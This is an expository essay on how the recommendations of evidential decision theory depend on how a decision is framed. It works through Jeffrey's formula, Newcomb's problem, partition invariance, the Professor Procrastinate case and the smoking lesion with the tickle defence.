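# How the recommendations of evidential decision theory depend on the framing of the decision problem

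## What does evidential decision theory calculate, and what is a framing?

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility, conditional on performing that act. Richard Jeffrey set out the theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), and objections to it led to its main rival, causal decision theory (CDT), in the 1970s. The two rules often agree, but they can recommend different acts when an act is evidence of something good or bad that it does not cause. Ahmed's *Evidential Decision Theory* summarises EDT as "Do what you most want to learn that you will do." What an agent most wants to learn depends on what it already believes, so two agents with the same desires, facing what looks like the same choice, can both follow EDT correctly and do opposite things.

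### From expected utility to Jeffrey's formula

Ahmed says that a theory of how people ought to choose is like a machine that takes in what an agent thinks and wants and produces a recommendation. Credences represent what the agent thinks. They are degrees of belief between 0 and 1 that obey the laws of probability. A credence need not rest on a record of past frequencies. The horse Red Cadeaux had never run in the Melbourne Cup before 2011, so nobody could look up how often he had won it, but a bettor could still be 75% confident that he would win that year. Utilities represent what the agent wants, using numbers that measure how much the agent values each outcome.

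Suppose this bettor must bet on either Red Cadeaux or Dunaden, and gives Dunaden the remaining 25% chance of winning. A winning bet on Red Cadeaux has a utility of 8, a winning bet on Dunaden 10, and a losing bet 0. The expected utility of a bet is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the bettor's credence in that outcome. This is 8 × 0.75 = 6 for Red Cadeaux and 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 for Dunaden, so the bettor should back Red Cadeaux.

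The bettor could use the same credences for both options because placing a bet is no indication of who will win. In many other decisions, the choice is evidence about the outcome. Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She concludes that she should not study, because she will be happier not having studied whether she passes (utility 5 against 1) or fails (−2 against −8). Her mistake is to ignore that studying makes passing more likely. If she is 90% confident of passing given that she studies and 20% confident given that she doesn't, studying has an expected utility of 1 × 0.9 − 8 × 0.1 = 0.1, and not studying has 5 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6.

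The repair consists in weighting each state by its credence *given the act*. Written generally, this is Jeffrey's formula:

V(A) = Σ P(S|A) × V(S & A), summed over all states S

Here A is an act (or option), which is something the agent can make true by choosing it. The states S form a partition, a set of propositions of which exactly one is true. P(S|A) is the agent's conditional credence in S given A, which probability theory defines as P(S & A) divided by P(A). The formula is therefore undefined for an act to which the agent already assigns zero credence. V(S & A) is the value of doing A in state S. If the states are detailed enough that S and A together settle everything the agent cares about, V(S & A) is the utility of the resulting outcome.

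Earlier theories, such as Leonard Savage's, distinguished acts, states and consequences from the start. As Joyce explains in the biographical entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*, Jeffrey treated all three as propositions and let whoever applies the theory decide which propositions count as which. Propositions about the agent's own acts therefore belong to the same space of possibilities as propositions about the weather, and the agent has credences about both.

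Decision theorists call V(A) the *news value* of A, because it measures how welcome it would be to learn that A is true. Many things other than acts also have news value. Jeffrey notes in *Decision* that one can prefer a sunny tomorrow to a rainy one while knowing that one can do nothing about the weather. EDT recommends the option with the highest news value.

The news value of a proposition can change when an agent's beliefs change, even if the agent's desires don't. This is because a proposition that can come true in several ways has the average value of those ways, weighted by their probabilities. Schwarz points out in *A note on the scaling of desirability* that if an agent prefers A to B, and then comes to think A is the more likely of the two given that one of them holds, "A or B" becomes better news. For example, if A is worth 10 and B is worth 0, then with the same desires "A or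 B" is worth 5 at even odds and 8 at odds of four to one in favor of A. The same applies to acts, since an act can also come true in several ways.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case comes from the physicist William Newcomb, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. A participant can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box that contains $1,000. Before the participant chooses, a predictor examines the participant and predicts the choice. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicts that the participant will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. The participant knows all of this except the prediction, and cares only about the money.

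| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, works out how good the predictor has to be before EDT recommends one box. Let R be the probability that the prediction is correct, the same for people who take one box and people who take two, and let utility be proportional to money. A participant who takes one box finds the million with probability R. A participant who takes both finds it only if the predictor erred, with probability 1 − R. So:

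V(one box) = R × 1,000,000

V(both boxes) = (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000 = 1,001,000 − R × 1,000,000

The first is larger when R × 2,000,000 exceeds 1,001,000, or R > 0.5005. At R = 0.9, the values are $900,000 and $101,000. The threshold depends on the ratio of the two prizes. If the large prize is only ten times the small one, R must exceed 0.55.

A predictor barely better than a coin is therefore enough for EDT to recommend taking one box. Nozick considered near-certainty crucial to the puzzle and assumed that everyone would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6, though Neal thinks he was wrong about what people would do. Jeffrey calls the high accuracy a red herring. In his version, taking one box wins as soon as the credence that the million is there is more than 0.001 higher given one box than given both. If the predictor is equally accurate for both kinds of participant, that difference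 is R − (1 − R) = 2R − 1, so the two thresholds are equivalent. Jeffrey's version is more useful because it shows that EDT's verdict depends only on how much this credence differs between the two acts, regardless of whether the participant is nearly sure that the opaque box is full or nearly sure that it is empty.

### The case for two boxes, and causal decision theory

The argument for taking both boxes doesn't use probabilities. The contents are already fixed. If the opaque box is full, taking both yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, and if it is empty, $1,000 instead of nothing. Taking both is $1,000 better in each column of the table, so decision theorists call it the dominant option. Schwarz's chapter adds a friend who has seen inside the box and can signal which choice would pay the participant more. The friend will signal to take both whether the box is full or empty, so the participant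 can take both without waiting for the signal.

The student with the exam also reasoned from dominance, and reasoned badly. Defenders of two-boxing reply that her choice affects whether she passes, while the participant's choice has no effect on what is in the box. CDT builds this difference into the rule. It recommends the act whose expected causal consequences are best. In the version due to David Lewis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets beside several others, the agent considers hypotheses K about how the things it cares about depend causally on its acts, and weights each by its plain credence P(K), with no conditioning on the act:

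U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(K & A), summed over all hypotheses K

In Newcomb's problem the hypotheses reduce to "the box is full" and "the box is empty". If the participant's credence that it is full is q, taking one box has an expected value of q × 1,000,000 and taking both has an expected value of q × 1,000,000 + 1,000. CDT therefore recommends taking both boxes for any q, and the calculation does not use R.

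One-boxers answer that most people who take one box leave with a million, while most who take two leave with a thousand. Two-boxers reply that people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but buying the ticket didn't make them rich. In the same way, they say, the one-boxers were simply the people who found a full box in front of them. Neither side disputes the other's arithmetic, yet they have argued for more than fifty years without settling the question, perhaps partly because they have different formal models of the problem in mind.

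### What a framing contains

For EDT, a framing is the agent's representation of a decision problem before it applies the rule. It consists of the options the agent distinguishes, the propositions it has beliefs about, its credences in those propositions, and the evidence it has already taken into account. Jeffrey has a similar notion, a "Bayesian frame", which consists of a probability distribution over possible worlds, a utility for each world, and an assignment of propositions to sentences. A framing excludes utilities, so the agent's desires can be the same under two framings of one problem that differ only in how they represent the situation.

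Each of the four parts feeds into Jeffrey's formula, and the formula produces none of them.

EDT compares only the acts on the agent's list of options, so it cannot recommend an act that is missing from the list. People disagree about what belongs on the list even in Newcomb's problem. Nozick stipulated that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it foresees that the participant will decide at random, which in effect penalizes using a coin. Neal sees no good reason to restrict how participants may choose, and so has to consider a third kind of act.

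The choice of propositions can distort a recommendation before the calculation begins. An online primer, *An Introduction to Evidential Decision Theory*, defines a state as something whose probability does not depend on the act. A reader pointed out in the comments that "the opaque box is full" is then not a state in Newcomb's problem, since its probability given one-boxing differs from its probability given two-boxing. An agent who kept both the definition and the states "full" and "empty" would have to give the million the same credence under either act, and two-boxing would come out $1,000 ahead. Jeffrey's formula does not require states to be independent of acts. It gives the same answer however the agent divides up the states, as long as the underlying credences stay the same, but it can only use distinctions that the agent draws.

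The usual telling of Newcomb's problem takes much for granted about the participant's credences. The accuracy R describes the predictor's performance across many participants, as an outside observer might measure it. The formula uses the participant's own credence that the box is full, given each act and everything the participant knows. To derive that credence from R, Neal needs an explicit condition that nothing the participant knows shifts the credence that the prediction is correct, given the act, away from R. This condition concerns the participant's beliefs, so inspecting the boxes could not establish it. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), likewise begin their treatment of an EDT agent in Newcomb's problem by saying that they need a probability distribution for what the agent believes. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*,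 complains that authors tend to assume such credences without relating them to the objective facts, and defines both EDT and CDT relative to a separate variable, the agent's subjective model of its world.

The fourth part, evidence, can reverse EDT's recommendation even if the predictor stays the same. Neal describes a population in which half the participants take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the two groups apart perfectly but cannot foresee anyone's random choice, so it predicts one box for everybody in the first group and two for everybody in the second. It is right 80% of the time. For a participant who knows only that figure, one box is worth $800,000 and both are worth $201,000, so EDT recommends one box. A participant who also knows how the predictor works and has noticed that they belong to the first group can infer that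 the box is full. One box is then worth $1,000,000 and both are worth $1,001,000, so EDT recommends both. A participant who knows they are in the second group can infer that the box is empty. One box is then worth nothing and both are worth $1,000, so EDT again recommends both. Neal's condition excludes such participants from the standard problem. That is a reasonable way to keep the problem fixed, but it means that the familiar verdict, "EDT takes one box", depends on a particular framing.

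Jeffrey compared decision theory to logic, which can be used to show that an argument is valid without establishing whether its premises are true. He thought that which probabilities and utilities suit a given predicament is a substantive question that the logic of decision leaves open, and he did not regard this as a gap in the theory. CDT also needs credences, as well as a view of what causes what. Even so, EDT is more sensitive to the choice of inputs. In Newcomb's problem, CDT gives the same answer whatever the participant believes about the predictor's skill, whereas EDT's answer depends on a small difference between two conditional credences. Those credences concern what the participant's own act is a sign of, and they are sensitive to how the participant describes themselves.

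### Framing in the psychologists' sense

The word "framing" is better known from psychology, where it has a different meaning. In *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman showed that people's preferences shift predictably when the same problem is worded differently. They found reversals in choices about money, both real and hypothetical, and about the loss of human lives. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) describe such reversals as violations of an invariance criterion of rational choice, and observe that whether people accept an option can depend on whether they see its downside as a cost or as an uncompensated loss. Ahmed borrows one of their examples, in which most people would drive 15 minutes to get a $15 jacket for $10, but not to get a $125 calculator for $120.

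An agent who follows EDT does not make this mistake. If two wordings express the same proposition, the agent assigns it one credence and one value, so the wording makes no difference. The framings that matter to EDT differ in content. A participant who thinks the million is much likelier given that they take one box has different beliefs about the world and about themselves from a participant who thinks it equally likely either way. Comparing their descriptions is not enough to show that either is inconsistent, whereas it is enough in the jacket and calculator example. We have to ask which of these beliefs a person facing the boxes has reason to accept.

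## Which redescriptions leave the recommendation unchanged?

An agent can divide up the possible states of the world in any way without changing EDT's recommendation, as long as the agent's credences and utilities stay the same. But two agents with identical beliefs and desires can get different recommendations if they list their options differently, such as when one lists an act that the other leaves out, or lists two acts where the other lists one.

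### Dividing the states

Decision theorists call the freedom to divide up states *partition invariance*. To prove it, start with the most detailed possibilities that the agent distinguishes. Call them worlds, and let u(w) be the utility of world w. The news value of any proposition X with a credence above zero is then the average utility of the worlds in which X is true, weighted by their credences given X:

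V(X) = Σ P(w|X) × u(w), summed over the worlds in which X is true

Now pick any partition and use Jeffrey's formula to work out the value of an act A. Each state S contributes P(S|A) × V(S & A). If we write out V(S & A) as an average over worlds, this contribution becomes:

Σ P(S|A) × P(w|S & A) × u(w), summed over the worlds in which S and A are both true

By the definition of conditional credence, P(S|A) is P(S & A)/P(A), and P(w|S & A) is P(w)/P(S & A). Their product is P(w)/P(A), which is just P(w|A), so S has dropped out. Exactly one state in the partition is true in each world, so adding up the contributions counts every world in which the agent does A exactly once. The total is Σ P(w|A) × u(w), or V(A). Nothing in the argument depends on which partition we picked, so every partition gives the same total. (A state that the agent rules out given A contributes nothing.)

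Take the student with the exam again, with simpler numbers. Passing is now worth 100 to her and studying costs her 20. She thinks she has a 0.9 chance of passing if she studies and a 0.3 chance if she doesn't. With "pass" and "fail" as the states:

V(study) = 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × (−20) = 70

V(don't study) = 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0 = 30

Suppose she instead divides the possibilities by whether the exam is easy or hard, which she considers equally likely whether or not she studies. If she studies, she is sure to pass an easy exam and has a 0.8 chance of passing a hard one. If she doesn't study, her chances of passing are 0.5 and 0.1. These credences fit her earlier ones, since 0.9 is the average of 1 and 0.8, and 0.3 is the average of 0.5 and 0.1. Studying is worth 80 if the exam is easy and 0.8 × 80 − 0.2 × 20 = 60 if it is hard, which averages to 70. Not studying is worth 50 if the exam is easy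 and 10 if it is hard, which averages to 30. She would get 70 and 30 again if she used all four combinations of easy or hard and pass or fail.

The theorem covers only agents who keep their credences fixed. Some people spread their credence evenly over the possibilities they list. A student who did this with "pass" and "fail" would give passing a credence of 1/2, and if she then split "pass" into "pass with distinction" and "bare pass", she would give it 2/3. EDT might well recommend something different to her afterwards, but this is because her credence in passing has changed.

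### Theories that need the right states

In Savage's (1954) theory, an act is a function that assigns an outcome to each state, and the agent weights the states by plain credences, P(S), whatever the act. *Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) gives the example of someone deciding whether to eat a wild berry that could be a blueberry or a poisonous tutsan berry. Eating it has a pleasant outcome in the blueberry states and an unpleasant one in the tutsan states. Plain credences work here because eating the berry is not evidence of which kind it is. In the exam example, using them repeats the student's original mistake. With a single credence p that she will pass, studying has an expected utility of 100p − 20 and not studying has 100p, which is higher for every p.

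A follower of Savage therefore has to look for states that are independent of the acts. The student can find some if she asks how passing depends on studying:

| | Passes either way (0.3) | Passes only if she studies (0.6) | Fails either way (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 80 | 80 | −20 |
| Don't study | 100 | 0 | 0 |

If her choice is not evidence about which column she is in, plain credences now give 70 for studying and 30 for not studying, the same values EDT gave with the naive states.

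Savage's theory also requires that an act and a state together lead to one definite outcome, and that the value of that outcome not vary with the state. Taken literally, this calls for a "grand world" that contains every distinction the agent might care about. Nobody can deliberate about that, so Savage let agents work with a coarser "small world". In one of his examples, a man choosing between a sedan and a convertible might treat owning each car as a definite outcome, even though his enjoyment of the convertible depends on things like whether he gets a long holiday somewhere warm.

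The problem of small worlds is that a coarse description can satisfy all of Savage's axioms and still misrepresent the agent's beliefs. Savage's theory infers credences from preferences between bets. Suppose an agent thinks hot and cold weather equally likely, and values an ice cream at 2 on a hot day and 1 on a cold day. A ticket for an ice cream if it is hot is then worth twice as much to the agent as a ticket for one if it is cold. In a small world where "ice cream" has a single value, we can only explain this by giving hot weather a credence of 2/3, when the agent's actual credence is 1/2.

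Jeffrey's formula avoids this mistake because "ice cream and hot" and "ice cream and cold" have separate values in it, and the value of plain "ice cream" is their weighted average. This doesn't work for an agent who has never considered the weather, because the agent has to form new credences when the question comes up, and these may not fit its old valuation of ice cream.

The requirement that states be independent of acts is ambiguous. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* explains that it could mean that the act is no evidence about the state, or that the act has no causal influence on it. In Newcomb's problem, the participant's choice has no causal influence on whether the box is "full" or "empty", and using these states with unconditional credences favors taking two boxes. The participant could instead use the states "the prediction is correct" and "the prediction is wrong", which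 are evidentially independent of the choice if the predictor is equally accurate whichever choice the participant makes. Unconditional credences then favor taking one box. Jeffrey's formula gives each choice the same value with either pair of states.

Lewis's version of CDT also uses plain credences, so it has to specify the partition. Its states are the causal hypotheses K, which Lewis called dependency hypotheses. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, notes that each must be maximally specific. The columns of the student's table are simple examples. In Newcomb's problem, "full" and "empty" qualify because each fixes what the participant would get from either choice. "The prediction is correct" does not qualify, because the contents of the box are already settled and the participant's choice then determines whether it is true.

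Khan counts partition invariance as a merit of EDT. It is an advantage over Savage's and Lewis's formulas, but some versions of CDT have it too. A questioner in *Decision theory and partition dependence* notes that James Joyce's causal theory does not need a special partition. Schwarz's textbook chapter also gives a causal formula that works with any sufficiently detailed states, replacing P(S|A) with the agent's credence that S would be the case if the agent did A. EDT and CDT therefore disagree about what it means to suppose that one does A, and partition invariance does not favor either side.

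### Dividing the options

Professor Procrastinate is the standard example of a choice that depends on how the agent divides up the options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), Holly Smith, then Holly Goldman, devised the case in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter gave a well-known variation in 1986. An editor asks Procrastinate to write a review. Accepting and writing it would be worth 60, accepting and not writing it 10, and declining 50. Procrastinate knows his habits, so his credence that he will write the review if he accepts is only 0.1.

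If his options are "accept" and "decline", accepting is worth 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 10 = 15 and declining is worth 50, so EDT recommends declining. If his options are "accept and write", "accept and don't write" and "decline", they are worth 60, 10 and 50, so EDT recommends accepting and writing. His credences and utilities are the same in both calculations.

Both lists distinguish cases in which he writes from cases in which he doesn't. With the short list, writing is part of the state of the world, and he gives it a credence of 0.1. With the long list, writing is part of what he chooses, so he doesn't use that credence. Partition invariance guarantees that "accept" is worth 15 however he divides up the states, but it doesn't determine whether he should compare declining with "accept" or with "accept and write".

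The value of a coarse option is a weighted average of the values of its parts, so splitting an option can raise the highest value on the list but never lower it. An agent who already lists all the parts can safely add the whole, because the whole can have the highest value only if every part with nonzero weight has it too. Schwarz reports that Jordan Howard Sobel argued that this conclusion holds in EDT but not in CDT.

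EDT can go wrong when the agent lists a general act as an option but can choose only some of the specific ways of performing it. Schwarz imagines a person who will be rewarded for closing her eyes unintentionally and punished for closing them intentionally. Say these are worth 10 and −10, and keeping her eyes open is worth 0. She can't make herself close them unintentionally, so she sensibly decides to keep them open. Suppose her credence is now 0.9 that if her eyes do close, it will be unintentional. Then "close my eyes" is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. EDT would recommend it if it were on her list, although the only way of closing her eyes that she can choose is worth −10.

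A description of an act can also contain too much information. Suppose the person with the berry is 80% confident that it is a blueberry, and values eating a blueberry at 5, eating a tutsan berry at −100 and leaving the bush alone at 0. "Eat a berry from this bush" is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 100 = −16. "Eat a blueberry" is worth 5, because that rules out eating a tutsan berry. An agent with "eat a blueberry" on their list of options would eat from the bush, even though they applied the formula correctly. We therefore need some account of which propositions belong on the list.

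### What counts as an option?

On the simplest account, which is close to how Jeffrey described acts in 1965, an agent's options are whatever she can bring about. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, objects with the example of Jane, a hiker who comes to a raging creek. She can ford it, and doing so has the highest expected utility because she could then continue without a detour. But the water is fast and mid-thigh deep, and she seriously doubts that she can get across. If "ford the creek" is an option, its value leaves out the possibility that she tries and fails, much as the value of "eat a blueberry" leaves out the poison. Hedden also imagines a double of Jane who has the same beliefs and desires but cannot ford her own creek. On the simple account, the two women ought to do different things, though neither could know this.

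Hedden attributes the simple account to Lewis as well as Jeffrey. Schwarz replies in *What are our options? (again)* that this misreads Lewis, who counted as options only propositions that the agent can make true *at will*. Lewis also wanted each option to specify the agent's *present* action in as much detail as the agent controls. Procrastinate's present action is his reply to the editor, so Lewis's account seems to imply that his options are to accept and to decline, and that he should decline.

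Other accounts of ability give Procrastinate a longer list of options. Smith at first held that an agent can do a sequence of acts if the agent can do the first, would then be able to do the second, and so on. Procrastinate can accept, and once he has accepted he can write, so "accept and write" is an option. Smith later thought that such an account is of no practical use to someone who would fail to write no matter what they intended now. On her second account, an agent can do something later only if they would do it if they now wanted to. If wanting today to write would make no difference to what Procrastinate does next month, "accept and write" is not an option.

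Moral philosophers have a parallel dispute about what Procrastinate is obliged to do, though they usually consider what he would in fact do rather than his credences. Possibilists hold that he should accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him. Actualists hold that he should decline, because he would not write if he accepted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, they disagree about which of the acts he can perform are relevant options.

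Jackson and Pargetter are actualists who accept both lists. In a passage reproduced in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), they say that the right set of options depends on which question one wants to answer. They conclude that Procrastinate ought to decline and also that he ought to accept and write, though he can't do both. Their defence, which appears in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), is that he can still do everything he ought to do. If he accepted and wrote, it would be false that he would fail to write after accepting, so he would have had no obligation to decline.

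Hedden points out that this defence doesn't apply to what an agent should do given their beliefs. Although Procrastinate can change whether he writes, writing next month can't change what he believes today. When he chooses, his credence that he will write is 0.1, and a theory on which he should both decline and accept gives him no guidance.

Hedden proposes that an agent's options are all and only the decisions the agent can make at that moment. Jane can decide to try to ford the creek, and the value of that decision reflects the risk of failure. Procrastinate can decide to accept or decide to decline. Whether he can also decide to accept and write depends on what it takes to make a decision. Michael Bratman holds that people cannot decide to do what they believe they would fail to do even if they decided to do it. On that view, Procrastinate cannot make this decision if he is convinced that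 he wouldn't write. Hedden adds that even if he could make it, it would have a low expected utility. Either way, Procrastinate has a single list of options, and declining is the best of them. Mullen (2018) defends a similar account, on which a person's options are typically the decisions they are certain they can make.

Schwarz agrees that options are something like decisions, but doubts that we can describe them in the ordinary way, as deciding to do this or that. In an example he borrows from Jeffrey, an experienced marksman aims at a distant target. The marksman controls his posture so finely that he is in effect choosing among thousands of combinations of forces in his joints. "Decide to shoot at the target" does not distinguish between these, and the marksman couldn't recognize a description that did. Schwarz also denies that an agent's mental states settle which decisions it can make.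 A demon might be watching the agent's brain, ready to intervene if the agent is about to decide to turn left. Hedden also considers this case, and responds that the demands of rationality do not apply to such an agent.

Schwarz suggests that we instead treat each internal state that can control the agent's behavior as an option, and give it a label that implies nothing about the outside world. His model is a robot that sends commands to its motors. Given a certain command, the robot might be 80% confident that it will move left and 20% confident that it will stay where it is. If it learns that the floor is slippery, these credences change, but the command remains the same option. Anything that could go wrong between the command and the movement is part of the states, where partition invariance applies. Schwarz thinks ordinary descriptions such as "eat a berry from the bush" are usually good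 enough, because how one picks the berry rarely matters.

Some restriction of EDT's options to what the agent can settle now seems right. If Procrastinate lists "accept and write" as an option and follows the recommendation, all he can do about it today is accept, and by his own estimate accepting is worth 15. The restriction doesn't decide every case, since an agent might also be able to commit now to a whole policy. Procrastinate's choice also still depends on how he sees himself. Suppose he can resolve today to accept and write, and let c be his credence that he will write the review given that he makes this resolution. Resolving to write is then worth 60c + 10(1 − c) = 10 + 50c, which is more than declining is worth if c is above 0.8. So he should accept if he has always kept such resolutions and decline if he has always broken them.

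## How does self-knowledge change the verdict in the smoking lesion case?

In the smoking lesion case, an agent that follows EDT refuses a cigarette as long as it doesn't know whether it craves one. If it learned whether it had the craving, it would smoke either way. The facts about tobacco and cancer are the same in all these situations, and only the agent's knowledge of its own motives differs. Some defenders of EDT conclude that the theory gives the same advice as CDT to anyone who knows their own motives.

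### The case

In the imaginary world of the smoking lesion case, smoking is harmless, but a lesion (or in some versions a gene) causes cancer and also makes people more likely to smoke. Smokers therefore get cancer more often than non-smokers. Isaacs and Levinstein's *Decision Theory Without Luminosity* traces the case to Allan Gibbard and William Harper's 1978 work. An online entry, *Smoking Lesion*, gives the usual verdicts. CDT recommends smoking, because abstaining can't remove a lesion, and "naive" EDT recommends abstaining, because smoking is a sign of cancer.

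To see where the naive verdict comes from, suppose that half of a group of 1,000 people have the lesion. Everyone with the lesion gets cancer, and nobody else does. Cancer has a utility of −100, and smoking has a utility of 10. The lesion affects smoking only by producing a craving, which 90% of people with the lesion and 10% of people without it have. Whether or not they have the lesion, 80% of people with the craving smoke, and 10% of people without the craving smoke.

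| | Lesion, smokes | Lesion, abstains | No lesion, smokes | No lesion, abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craving | 360 | 90 | 40 | 10 |
| No craving | 5 | 45 | 45 | 405 |

Suppose an agent takes itself to be a typical member of this population and has no idea whether it has the craving. Of the 450 smokers, 365 have the lesion, and of the 550 abstainers, 135 do. So:

V(smoke) = 10 − 100 × 365/450 ≈ −71

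V(abstain) = −100 × 135/550 ≈ −25

If the agent doesn't know whether it has the craving, EDT recommends abstaining by a wide margin. If it notices that it has the craving, only the first row of the table is relevant. In that row, 90% of smokers (360 of 400) and 90% of abstainers (90 of 100) have the lesion, so smoking is worth −80 and abstaining −90. If the agent instead notices that it lacks the craving, its credence that it has the lesion is 10% whether or not it smokes, so smoking is worth 0 and abstaining −10.

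The verdict reverses because the two values calculated without self-knowledge average over different mixtures of people. Eight in nine smokers have the craving, so the average for smoking, −71, is close to the −80 that cravers get from smoking. Only two in eleven abstainers have it, so the average for abstaining, −25, is much closer to the −10 that non-cravers get from abstaining than to the −90 that cravers get. Statisticians call this pattern confounding. An agent that doesn't know whether it has the craving treats abstaining as evidence that it lacks the craving. Once it knows, abstaining provides no further evidence, and smoking is better by the 10 it gets from the cigarette.

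EDT can also recommend that the agent avoid finding out. If the agent expects to smoke whatever it learns, learning is worth −40, the average of −80 and 0, while staying ignorant and abstaining is worth −25. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that followers of EDT will sometimes accept a loss to avoid information. They count this against the theory because they think credences based on more true information can't be a worse guide to action.

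### The tickle defence

In this example the craving *screens off* smoking from the lesion. E screens off A from B if P(B|A & E) = P(B|E), so learning A doesn't change the probability of B for an agent who already knows E. The *tickle defence* of EDT is the argument that an agent's knowledge of its own motives screens off its act from whatever caused those motives. If this is right, a sensible follower of EDT never makes the calculation that gives −71 and −25, because it notices whether it wants to smoke before it decides.

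The tickle defense takes its name from an imaginary version of Newcomb's problem in which the participant feels a tickle in the left little finger if and only if the opaque box is full. A participant who attends to the tickle learns nothing more about the box from their choice, and so should take both boxes. Real agents can't count on such a signal. The discussion of a forum post, *The Smoking Lesion Doesn't Really Distinguish EDT from CDT*, points out that versions of the smoking case even differ on whether the agent can check if it enjoys smoking.

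The philosopher Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that a rational agent always has a substitute, which is now called a *metatickle*. This is a proposition T that describes the agent's beliefs and desires. Eells assumed that a common cause, such as the lesion, can make a rational person smoke only by giving that person beliefs and desires in light of which smoking is the best act. He also assumed that the agent believes this about itself. Khan sets out the rest of the argument in a few steps, with C for the common cause and A for the act:

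1. Once we fix the agent's beliefs and desires, the cause makes no further difference to the act: P(A|T & C) = P(A|T & not-C).
2. The agent knows its beliefs and desires, so P(T) = 1, and T can be dropped from the formula: P(A|C) = P(A|not-C).
3. Probabilistic independence is symmetrical, so the act is no evidence about the cause: P(C|A) = P(C|not-A).
4. The act was evidence of cancer only because it was evidence of the cause. It is therefore no evidence of cancer either, and EDT recommends smoking.

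The first step would fail if the lesion also affected how people reason from their beliefs and desires to an act. Eells replied that a rational agent will regard such an influence as negligible compared with its training and the other causes of its rationality. Slips raise a similar difficulty. Some people with the craving don't smoke, and if the lesion made these lapses more or less common, smoking would still be evidence about the lesion after the agent had noticed its craving. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* makes the related point that an agent who might fail to carry out its choices needs a further assumption to get from screening off by choices to screening off by acts.

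The second step assumes that the agent has full access to its own beliefs and desires. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) complains that Eells doesn't make clear where this knowledge comes from, or whether T describes the agent's attitudes at the start or the end of deliberation.

### Deliberation as a source of information

Huttegger answers that the agent learns about itself by deliberating. He builds on a model by Brian Skyrms, in which an agent has a credence about which act it will choose and revises that credence while deliberating. In Newcomb's problem, let p be the participant's current credence that they will take both boxes. Let a be their credence that the opaque box is full given that they take one box, and b their credence that it is full given that they take both. By Jeffrey's threshold, taking one box is better whenever a − b is more than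 0.001.

Under Skyrms's rule, p rises while taking both boxes has the higher value, falls while taking one box does, and stays constant while the two are equal. If a and b stay fixed, for example at 0.9 and 0.1, p falls to zero and the participant takes one box. But the tickle defence implies that a and b should approach each other as the participant gains self-knowledge. Skyrms represented this by making the gap between them depend on p, so that it shrinks to zero as the participant becomes certain of either act.

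The result is awkward for Eells. Suppose the gap is 3.2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the participant's probability of taking both boxes. When the participant is undecided, the gap is 0.8 and taking one box is far better, so p falls. The gap narrows as p falls, and at a p of about 0.0003 it is 0.001, which makes the two acts equally good. If p fell further, taking both boxes would become better and p would rise again. The participant is therefore stuck, 99.97% sure of taking one box but unable to settle on it. Only someone who starts out more than 99.97% sure of taking both boxes ends up certain of doing so. Eells responded by adding a sense of urgency that drives the agent out of indecision. Huttegger objects that this urgency is a feature of the agent that its beliefs and desires don't express, so adding it creates a new decision theory instead of defending the old one.

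Huttegger keeps Skyrms's rule for p but lets a and b change on their own account. Whenever a is greater than b, a falls and b rises. Once they are equal, they stay equal. In his simplest model they always add up to 1:

| a | b | Value of one box | Value of both boxes | What happens to p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | $900,000 | $101,000 | falls |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | $600,000 | $401,000 | falls |
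| 0.5005 | 0.4995 | $500,500 | $500,500 | pauses |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | rises towards 1 |

At first the participant leans towards taking one box. In Skyrms's model, deliberation would stop at the third row, because p has stopped changing. Huttegger sees no reason to stop there, since the act is still evidence about the box and the participant may have more to learn about their own inclinations. As they learn more, the gap closes further. Taking both boxes then becomes better and remains so until the participant is certain of doing it.

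The odds in the last row are even because a and b must add up to 1. If a and b can vary independently, they may become equal at any value, and the participant still ends up taking both boxes. In one version that Huttegger describes, the participant also becomes certain that the opaque box is empty.

These models answer Skyrms, but they don't show that a and b must converge. Huttegger uses convergence to express Eells's idea, and once the gap between a and b has closed, EDT unsurprisingly recommends the dominant act. His contribution is to show that an agent that starts out knowing little about itself can reach that point gradually, without stalling on the way. The gap doesn't have to close completely. In the smoking example, smoking is better once the difference between the two credences in the lesion is below 10/100, or 0.1. For the ignorant agent, the difference is about 0.57.

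The value at which a and b meet makes no difference in these two cases, because taking both boxes and smoking are each better in every state, but it can matter in others. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, imagines a cinema-goer who wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. The cinema flashes the word "popcorn" on the screen, too briefly for anyone to notice, if and only if there is some. The cinema-goer is suggestible and nearly sure that they will go to the lobby only if the signal has influenced them. Going is therefore evidence that there is popcorn, and EDT recommends it. The more the cinema-goer expects to go, the more confident they become that there is popcorn, until they are confident of it whichever act they consider. Their act is then no longer evidence of popcorn, as Eells wanted, but EDT still recommends going. Sobel thinks going is plainly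 irrational for someone who started out nearly sure that there was nothing to buy.

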